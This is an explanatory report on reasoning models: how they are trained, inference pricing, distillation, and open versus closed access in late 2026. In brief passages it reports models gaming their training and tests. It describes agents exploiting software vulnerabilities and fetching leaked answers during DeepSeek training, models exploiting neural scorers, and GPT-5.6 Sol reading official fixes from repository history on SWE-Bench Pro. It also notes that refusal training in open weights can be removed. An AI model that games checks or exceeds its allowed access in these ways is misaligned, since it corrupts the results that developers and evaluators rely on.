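# How falling inference prices and distillation widen access to capable reasoning models

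## Reasoning models and the ways people get access to them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended deliberation before its final answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and as of the end of 2026 nearly every leading general-purpose model works this way. The deliberation makes models better at mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. It also makes each answer more expensive, because the model has to generate more text. Who can use these models, at what price and on whose terms has changed quickly since 2024, which affects how well anyone can prevent the models' misuse.

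### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets most of it. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A 300-word answer takes about 400 repetitions.

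A model makes its predictions using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field published in February 2026, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and, in the case of a reasoning model, to work through a problem before answering.

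Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and the model is in effect a very large file. Few organisations can afford to train one, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The developer pays for training once per model, but somebody pays for inference every time a person asks a question.

### What the deliberation adds

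Suppose a coat costs 50 dollars. The shop raises the price by 20 percent and later cuts the new price by 20 percent. What does the coat cost now?

A model that answers at once has to commit to a number in its first few tokens. The tempting continuation is "50 dollars", because the rise and the cut look as if they cancel, and it is wrong. A reasoning model first writes something like this:

> Twenty percent of 50 is 10, so the price goes up to 60. Twenty percent of 60 is 12, so the cut brings it down to 48. To check, 50 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 48.

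Then it gives its final answer: "The coat costs 48 dollars." The working before the answer is called the reasoning trace. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the intermediate results it has written, so the last step is only a subtraction. Today's models can solve a problem this small without a trace, but traces help on problems with far more steps.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real responses, of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced each clue to fit. The reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on the coffee bean. In 2025, reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Reasoning traces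 can also drift off topic, repeat themselves or reach no useful result, and users pay for those tokens too.

The trace is often much longer than the answer, and users can usually choose roughly how long it gets. OpenAI's model documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and a limit of 128,000 output tokens, about the length of a novel. The provider decides whether to show users the full trace, summarize it or hide it. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried a new Chinese model through its developer's paid interface, which returned the trace with the answer, and he saved the trace to a separate file.

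A reasoning trace records a method as well as a result, and other models can learn from it. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability for a small fraction of what the teacher cost to develop.

### Closed models, open-weight models and safeguards

Developers release models in two main ways. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters.

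The term "open-weight" implies less openness than the older term "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, keeps "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few of the best-known models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplies the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who downloads one of these models can run and alter it but could not rebuild it from scratch.

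Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some of them into the model, mainly by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Filters, monitoring and account bans operate outside the model, on the computers that serve it, so they work only while whoever runs those computers wants them there.

### Three routes to a capable model

The most familiar route is to pay a provider for a closed model. Requests go to the provider's servers, so the provider can see each one, refuse it, and close the user's account. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes how the company uses this control with its most capable generally available model. By default, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring, with exceptions for eligible business customers. Automatic checks divert many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Security teams and life scientists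 whose legitimate work suffers can apply to a verification program for adjusted safeguards. Ordinary customers also depend on the provider to keep the model available. When access to the earlier Fable 5 became unavailable in 2026, they had to wait until Anthropic restored it.

With an open-weight model, the user can instead pay any host, meaning any company that runs a copy on its own servers. The developer may be one of several hosts. Amazon rents out its open-weight model Ergo through its cloud service Bedrock, but customers can also download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of a single hosting company, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's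 own developer interface had handled at the end of March. A host can see requests, refuse them and ban customers, just as the provider of a closed model can. But a banned customer can take the same request to another host of the same model, and the developer sees requests only when it is the host.

The remaining route is to run a smaller model on one's own machine. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. Stored in a common compressed format, at half a byte per parameter, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. The model drew more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise in popularity the site had recorded, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Hugging Face报告*. Small models are weaker than the best large ones, though they follow them closely: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*,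 a list of that research group's measurements, includes a finding from August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. (The frontier is the set of most capable models available at a given date.)

When a person runs a model at home, nobody else can see their requests, refuse them or cut off access. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse certain requests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that anyone who holds the weights can often reverse this easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also stresses that release is permanent, since copies continue to circulate beyond any monitoring even if the developer takes down the download page. Many legitimate users want this independence because their data stays with them and no provider can change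 or retire the model they have built on. Some kinds of safety research are also impossible without the weights.

### Four barriers

Four separate barriers can keep a person from using a capable model: price, permission, hardware and skill. A price cut lowers only the first, so a model can become cheaper and still be inaccessible to some people.

Inference prices have fallen from one model version to the next. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, and charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI made the same cut when it replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

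Developers can tighten restrictions on a model's use even as they cut prices. OpenAI paired its price cut with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which it said may interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A security researcher could therefore find the new model cheaper but less useful. Some models are not sold to the general public at any price. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone in September, it reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

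Open weights remove most of the permission barrier, but users then need hardware that can run the model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each. It uses only 55 billion of them for any one token, which Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, credits for its speed and low running cost, but a machine still has to store them all. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model Willison tried, belongs to what its developer's Kimi blog calls the "3T" class, for three trillion parameters, and would need nearly three times the space. Using a model can therefore be expensive even when its weights are free. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, describes businesses that accept the higher cost of hosting Ergo themselves to keep their data on the premises.

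Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent, according to a summer 2026 report summarized in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Download counts understate the use of large models, though, because a host needs to download a model only once to serve thousands of customers. Those customers pay the host instead of needing their own hardware, and the price they pay can fall.

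Skill is the hardest barrier to measure. Part of it is the technical skill to run a model. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), it was unclear how easily outsiders could run Ergo at first, because Amazon had tuned it for its own chips. A hosted service removes that difficulty, but it helps much less when a user cannot frame the task, carry out the advice or notice a wrong answer. A chemist can do more chemistry than a layperson can with the same subscription, and one of the main disputes about misuse is how much that gap closes as models improve.

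### Where models stand in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available closed models with a score of 368 on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with the best open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights on 4 November, scored 337, a level the best closed models had reached about three months earlier. Ergo, released on 1 December, led the American open-weight models with 323. Developers may have stronger unreleased models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 and $10 from its developer and Ergo cost $1 and $3 on Bedrock. The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the task. In the comparison that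 Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering (77.9 to 75.2), but only about half as high on the scientific tasks of Terminal-Bench Science (35.7 to 70.2).

The price of reaching a given level of performance falls every year, so work that only a well-funded laboratory could once pay for becomes affordable for small firms and then for individuals. Distillation also widens access by transferring ability from stronger models to cheaper ones, some small enough to run on a home computer. When a developer publishes the weights of a distilled model, the company that built the stronger model cannot control who uses the distilled one.

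## How models are trained to deliberate, and why longer deliberation helps

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, can write out reasoning steps when prompted, but it does so unreliably. Developers turn it into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

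### Learning from answers a program can check

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check. A mathematics problem works if its answer is a number, and a programming task works if test cases can show whether the code is correct. Nobody has to write a worked solution or grade the reasoning. The approach became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1*, four months after OpenAI released o1.

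DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, in this way alone. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, every attempt consisting of a trace and a final answer. A checking program rewarded correct answers, and also rewarded the model for marking where the trace ended and the answer began. It did not judge the reasoning itself. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others at the same question, which gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization. An attempt with reward r_i gets this "advantage":

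A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these scores. To keep the changes small, training caps how much one update can gain from shifting an attempt's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

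Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets +0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) treats this as a basic limitation of the method. Another limitation is that every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so training reinforces even pointless steps when the final answer is right.

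Training on this crude signal raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 steps. Its traces also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried another approach presumably succeeded more often, so training made those behaviors more common. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training. It also used R1 to train smaller models.

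DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers. Models can cheat ordinary checking programs too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a newer model, describes agents (models that act through software tools) exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities during training and obtaining leaked answers from software package servers. The report calls the training procedure unremarkable and attributes essentially all the gains to a larger and better supply of checkable tasks, many of which the model helped to build.

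### New ability or better habits?

Researchers disagree about how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from this training. One test is to give the base model and the trained model hundreds of attempts at each problem and count the problems each solves at least once. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the trained models did better with a single attempt, but with many attempts they often had no advantage and sometimes solved fewer problems than the base model. These results suggest that training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. The paper argues, however, that a curriculum can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Standard training cannot easily do this because problems the model never solves provide no training signal.

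*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the base model already holds most of the ability. In its experiment, a base model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, but the trained model's preferred token was substituted wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4 percent of the tokens this way recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. In 16 responses to an AIME problem, the trained model produced an average of 3.2 distinct openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The result covers mathematics, where base models have seen many worked examples, and may not hold for tasks that are rarer in their training data.

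### Two ways to spend more on an answer

After training, users can get better answers from the same model by paying for more computation. The simplest way is to have the model write a longer reasoning trace. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so it does very little if it answers a hard problem immediately. A longer trace adds calculation and gives the model more opportunity to find a mistake before its final answer.

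The alternative is to run the model several times on the same problem. If the answers are short enough to compare, software can take a majority vote. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least three of five are right is about 68 percent. Voting does slightly better if the wrong answers differ, since two matching correct answers can then win. In *DeepSeek-R1*, voting over 16 attempts raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. But voting favors the model's most common answer even when it is wrong. If each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time and the wrong attempts agree, a vote of five is right about 32 percent of the time.

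With a checker, only one attempt has to succeed, rather than a majority. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the standard formula: if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For ten attempts with a 20 percent chance each, the result is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.

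The 68 and 89 percent figures assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of solving this particular problem. An average success rate over many problems can't be used as that chance. A model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest averages 20 percent, but it still solves only 20 percent of them when given ten attempts at each.

The 89 percent figure also depends on a perfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first attempt it accepts. Ten attempts then yield a correct answer about 78 percent of the time, and no number of attempts can raise that above 83 percent. The cap is much lower on harder problems. If only 1 percent of attempts are right, about five in six accepted answers are wrong. Code, for example, can pass its tests and then fail on other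 inputs. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites work on programming tasks which found that such false passes become more common as the model's accuracy falls, and concluded that they limit what repeated attempts can achieve even with unlimited computation.

### Why accuracy tends to follow the logarithm

Plots of accuracy against computation often show a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. For repeated attempts, the reason is that problems differ enormously in difficulty. Imagine a test with four equal groups of problems, on which a model's chance of success per attempt is 1 in 2, 1 in 20, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. With independent attempts and a perfect checker, the formula gives these results:

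| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

Each tenfold increase makes roughly one more group of problems solvable and adds 22 to 25 points. After that the curve flattens, because few unsolved problems remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) develops the mathematics of this effect and uses the spread of problem difficulty to explain why some models and tests don't follow the usual pattern.

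Longer reasoning traces may help because problems need different amounts of work. If some take 500 tokens and others 5,000 or 50,000, each doubling of the trace lets the model finish another batch of problems. But nobody has derived a general law, and *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) lists the difficulty of the problems and the accuracy of feedback among the factors that affect the result. The Oxford researcher Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, found that using 100 times more computation to answer commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning test from about 20 to about 80 percent, or about nine points per doubling. Some models improve more slowly on some tests or level off below 80 percent.

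A model's test score means little without its token budget, the most tokens it may spend on a task. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that gains from reasoning keep costs high, because users pay for a long reasoning trace every time they need one.

### Where more deliberation does not help

Extra computation helps a model most when it is competent at a task but not yet reliable. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a weak model mostly repeats its failures, and a strong one has already solved most of the problems. A reasoning trace can combine facts the model knows, but without a search tool it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy on simple mathematics problems levelled off at moderate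 amounts of computation. Accuracy on competition problems and graduate-level science questions kept improving with much more computation, though not indefinitely.

Beyond that limit, models fail on hard puzzles even when they deliberate longer. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved 83.8 percent of the easiest puzzles and 5.7 percent of the hardest. The models tested averaged roughly 4,000 to 11,000 tokens of output on the easiest puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest. The difficulty of the puzzles, rather than the length of the traces, caused the failures, but the longer traces did not prevent them. The limit is higher for newer models.

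Longer reasoning traces can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits they had if they had an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its traces lengthened. In the traces, models tried to use every number in the prompt. The researchers also ranked several answers to each question by length. On questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent among the shortest answers to 30 percent among the longest. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a model may reason for longer after it has already made a mistake. But Claude Opus 4 also did worse when the researchers asked it for more reasoning. They had designed these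 questions to provoke the problem, and accuracy did not fall in this way on standard arithmetic tests.

Many tasks have no checker to pick out the best of several attempts, which limits how much repeated attempts can help. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. Taking a majority vote over three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra used three times the tokens and added only 0.5 points. Picking the best of the three by comparing them with the reference answer added 4.5 points, but a real user has no reference answer. Asking for more reasoning did not help, but this was a mild test because the higher setting used only 12 percent more tokens.

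### Effort settings

The effort levels users can choose vary by provider and model. Claude Fable 5.2 has five and defaults to "high", the middle one. Google Cloud lists three for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with "medium" as the default. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to the setting, describes it as a signal about behaviour and not a strict limit, so at a low level the model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at a higher one. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, separate from the effort level, in which the model does more work on each answer.

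Developers have to train a model to respond to reasoning-effort settings. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes two common methods. Developers can show the model example answers of the desired length for each effort level. They can also penalize each token during reinforcement learning, more heavily when the prompt requests low effort. The two methods can be combined.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with a penalty on length. A line at the start of the prompt states an effort value from 1 to 100, and the reward for each attempt falls in proportion to the length of its trace, up to a cap. The penalty per token shrinks exponentially as the effort value rises. Training compares attempts only with others at the same effort value, so a long attempt at high effort is never judged against a short one at low effort. Users of DeepSeek's paid interface can choose values of 50, 75 or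 100, labelled "low", "high" and "max".

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, raising the effort value from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, with roughly 2.5 times the output tokens. That is about seven points per doubling, close to Ord's typical slope. Accuracy on DeepSWE, the software engineering test, rose from 66.0 to 74.2 percent. Values between 60 and 80 achieved most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last step up to 100 made the agents' work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for only marginal gains. Anthropic similarly tells customers that Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain at "high" and that "max" often adds little.

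Raschka points to test results in which a smaller OpenAI model at high reasoning effort sometimes matched a larger one at low effort. Someone with access only to the smaller model can therefore close part of the gap by letting it reason longer.

Average gains can hide losses on particular tasks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at every available effort level. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. They ran each task once per level and found that such reversals occur about as often as chance would produce, so the result does not show that the extra effort made the model worse. Still, a user who pays for more effort may get a worse result on a given task.

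Some of the apparent benefit of high effort in these tests came from models looking up the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at "xhigh". When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at "xhigh" dropped from 77.3 to 59.1 percent.

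Choosing the right level in advance is difficult. When Sun and colleagues asked models to pick a level from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random. Starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only after a failed check worked better. Compared with always using the highest level, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17.4 percent. Part of the improvement came from giving failed tasks a second attempt. The approach also depends on a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

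## What one answer costs and how it is priced

Higher effort costs more because providers bill for every token a model writes, including the reasoning trace. They also charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. Most of that difference comes from how chips run language models.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A chip can process a prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available at once. Generating output is slower. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one.

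Fetching a model's parameters takes much longer than calculating one token. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can read roughly 3 trillion bytes and perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second. At those rates, fetching 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 10 milliseconds. Calculating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 60 billion in all, and 0.06 milliseconds. The chip can therefore read a 2,000-token prompt in about 0.12 seconds, with a single fetch. Writing 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 fetches and 20 seconds, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle for more than 99 percent of that time.

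Providers fill the idle time by batching, or working on many users' requests at once, so that each fetch produces one token for every request. With 100 requests, the chip in this example produces 100 tokens in about the time it needed for one, and the cost per token falls almost a hundredfold. The cost per token stops falling at around 170 requests, when the calculation takes as long as the fetch. Someone who runs a model at home for their own use has no other requests to batch, so a large host can usually produce tokens more cheaply.

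Smaller batches give each user a faster answer but spread each fetch over fewer users, which is one reason faster answers cost more. Anthropic charges double for Fable 5.2's "fast mode", which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly.

Memory also limits batch size. To avoid repeating work, the model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation in a key-value cache. Each request has its own cache, and the chip must read it to generate each new token. A long reasoning trace enlarges the cache, so fewer requests fit in a batch and later tokens cost the provider more than early ones. Prices usually don't reflect this. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a 900,000-token request to most of its recent models costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one. Its small model Haiku 5.5 is an exception, with rates five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

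### How providers cut the cost

One method is to store the parameters less precisely. Using one byte per parameter instead of two halves the data the chip has to fetch, and using half a byte halves it again. The rounding reduces accuracy, usually very slightly at one byte and more below that.

A design called mixture of experts also reduces the calculation for each token. The developer divides much of the model into separate blocks called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the calculation is about one-eighteenth of what using all of them would take. As with Ergo, the design does not reduce the memory the model occupies. Different tokens in a batch also use different experts, so a host needs heavy traffic to keep all the experts in use.

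In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared open-weight models on a test of graduate-level science questions as of November 2025. Mixture-of-experts models offered much of the best value at moderate and high spending, while conventional models did better at low spending. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so some of their advantage may come from other improvements.

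Developers have also shrunk the key-value cache. According to DeepSeek figures cited in Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026), V4 needs 10 percent of the cache memory and 27 percent of the calculation per token that V3.2 needs on a million-token text. V4.1-Flash, released in September, uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, and its cache takes up a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation's (DeepSeek, 2026).

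Providers can keep a cache between requests too. If the next request begins with the same text, the model doesn't have to process that text again, and the provider charges a much lower "cached input" price for it. This matters most for agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens to the history, the model receives 1.05 million input tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new. At Fable 5.2's ordinary input price of $8 per million, all 1.05 million would cost $8.40. With caching, Anthropic charges $10 per million to process and store the new tokens and $0.20 per million to reuse the old ones, so the total drops to $1.19.

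### From tokens to a bill

The cost of one request is a sum of three products:

cost = input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + (reasoning + answer tokens) × output price

"Input tokens" here means tokens not already in the cache. Reasoning tokens cost the same as answer tokens, and customers pay for them even when the provider hides the reasoning. The output rate in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, for example, covers "response and reasoning". The formula leaves out some smaller charges, such as the fee for storing text in a cache. Using tools also costs extra. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and they also charge for the tokens the searches add.

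Two models from spring 2026 show how the formula works. DeepSeek V4 Pro then cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. Suppose a user sends each model 2,000 tokens and gets back 20,000, most of them reasoning:

- V4 Pro: 2,000 × $1.74/million + 20,000 × $3.48/million = $0.0035 + $0.0696, or about $0.073.
- GPT-5.4 mini: 2,000 × $0.75/million + 20,000 × $4.50/million = $0.0015 + $0.0900, or about $0.092.

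When both models write the same amount, V4 Pro is about a fifth cheaper. Its input price is more than twice as high, but this matters little because the prompt makes up less than 5 percent of either bill. Models rarely write the same amount, though, and V4 Pro becomes the more expensive of the two once it needs more than about 25,300 output tokens. At 40,000, it costs $0.143.

A cheap attempt is also worth little if it usually fails. Cost per solved task takes this into account:

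cost per solved task = average cost of one attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose V4 Pro writes 40,000 tokens and solves 80 percent of some set of tasks, while GPT-5.4 mini writes 20,000 and solves 40 percent. (The success rates are invented.) V4 Pro becomes the cheaper model again:

| Assumption | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both write 20,000 tokens | $0.073 per attempt | $0.092 per attempt |
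| V4 Pro writes 40,000 tokens | $0.143 per attempt | $0.092 per attempt |
| V4 Pro also succeeds twice as often (80% to 40%) | $0.178 per solved task | $0.229 per solved task |

The ranking would flip again if GPT-5.4 mini solved more than 51 percent of the tasks. In real tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Those figures count only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the cost of each model's failed attempts.

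The result is an average over the whole set, and some tasks may remain unsolved however often the user retries. The definition also assumes that recognizing a failure is free. If checking each attempt takes $2 worth of a person's time, the cost per solved task rises to $2.68 for V4 Pro and $5.23 for GPT-5.4 mini. The token price then hardly matters, and a more reliable model can be better value even at many times the token price.

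### List prices in late 2026

The table below shows standard prices per million tokens and what the same query (2,000 tokens in, 20,000 out) would cost on each model. The closed models' rates come from Anthropic's and Google Cloud's price lists and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. For the open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro's rates come from Blanco's *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (2026), and Ergo's are what Amazon charges on Bedrock. V4 Pro's are the September rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and V4.1-Flash's are the October rates in Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

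| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Example query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.82 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (short prompts) | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
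| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (peak hours) | Open | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.08 |
| Ergo | Open | $1.00 | $3.00 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (peak hours) | Open | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.02 |

Haiku 5.5, a closed model, costs less than any open-weight model in the table, though Anthropic recommends it for simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting text into categories.

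The last column assumes that every model writes the same number of tokens and ignores differences in how models divide text. Anthropic warns that its models since Opus 4.7 may use up to 35 percent more tokens for the same text than earlier ones, which would raise the cost of that text by up to 35 percent if the token price stayed the same. Comparing the cost of whole tasks avoids both problems. In September, the research firm Rhodium found that a standardized task cost between $0.04 and $0.50 on most of the leading Chinese models and about $2 to $4 on the most expensive Claude tier, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

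### Why price differs from cost

A list price is a business decision, and it can change a lot while the cost of serving the model stays about the same. DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's output price by 75 percent in the spring, from $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens. Codersera suggested that a price near cost would leave developers little reason to host the model themselves. In August, DeepSeek raised the price to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The peak hours match the working day in Beijing, when users compete for the same chips. Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on 1 December because a promotion ended.

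Competitors' prices matter too. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and, according to Blanco, 2.34 times as much as Moonshot's previous flagship. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes Chinese developers as deliberately choosing different strategies, with some competing on cost and at least one charging frontier prices for a model of frontier ability.

Outsiders can estimate the markup on open-weight models because anyone may host them. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition among hosts to hold prices close to the cost of the hardware. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists the hosting company's price for that model as $0.18 per million output tokens, or $0.09 if the customer can wait a day. DeepSeek itself charged $0.28 until August and then $1.32 at peak hours. Unless Doubleword sells at a loss, most of DeepSeek's peak price was markup. Competition does not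 always lower prices, however. Doubleword charges $3.96 for the larger V4 Pro, the same as DeepSeek does at peak hours.

A host's price may also include nothing for the developer who paid to train the model. Rhodium found that cloud companies usually pay Chinese developers no fee for hosting their open-weight models, according to Huxiu. Some developers now want a share. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement, under which Moonshot can take up to 30 percent. Only the developer of a closed model knows what it costs to serve, and the model's price also has to help pay for training.

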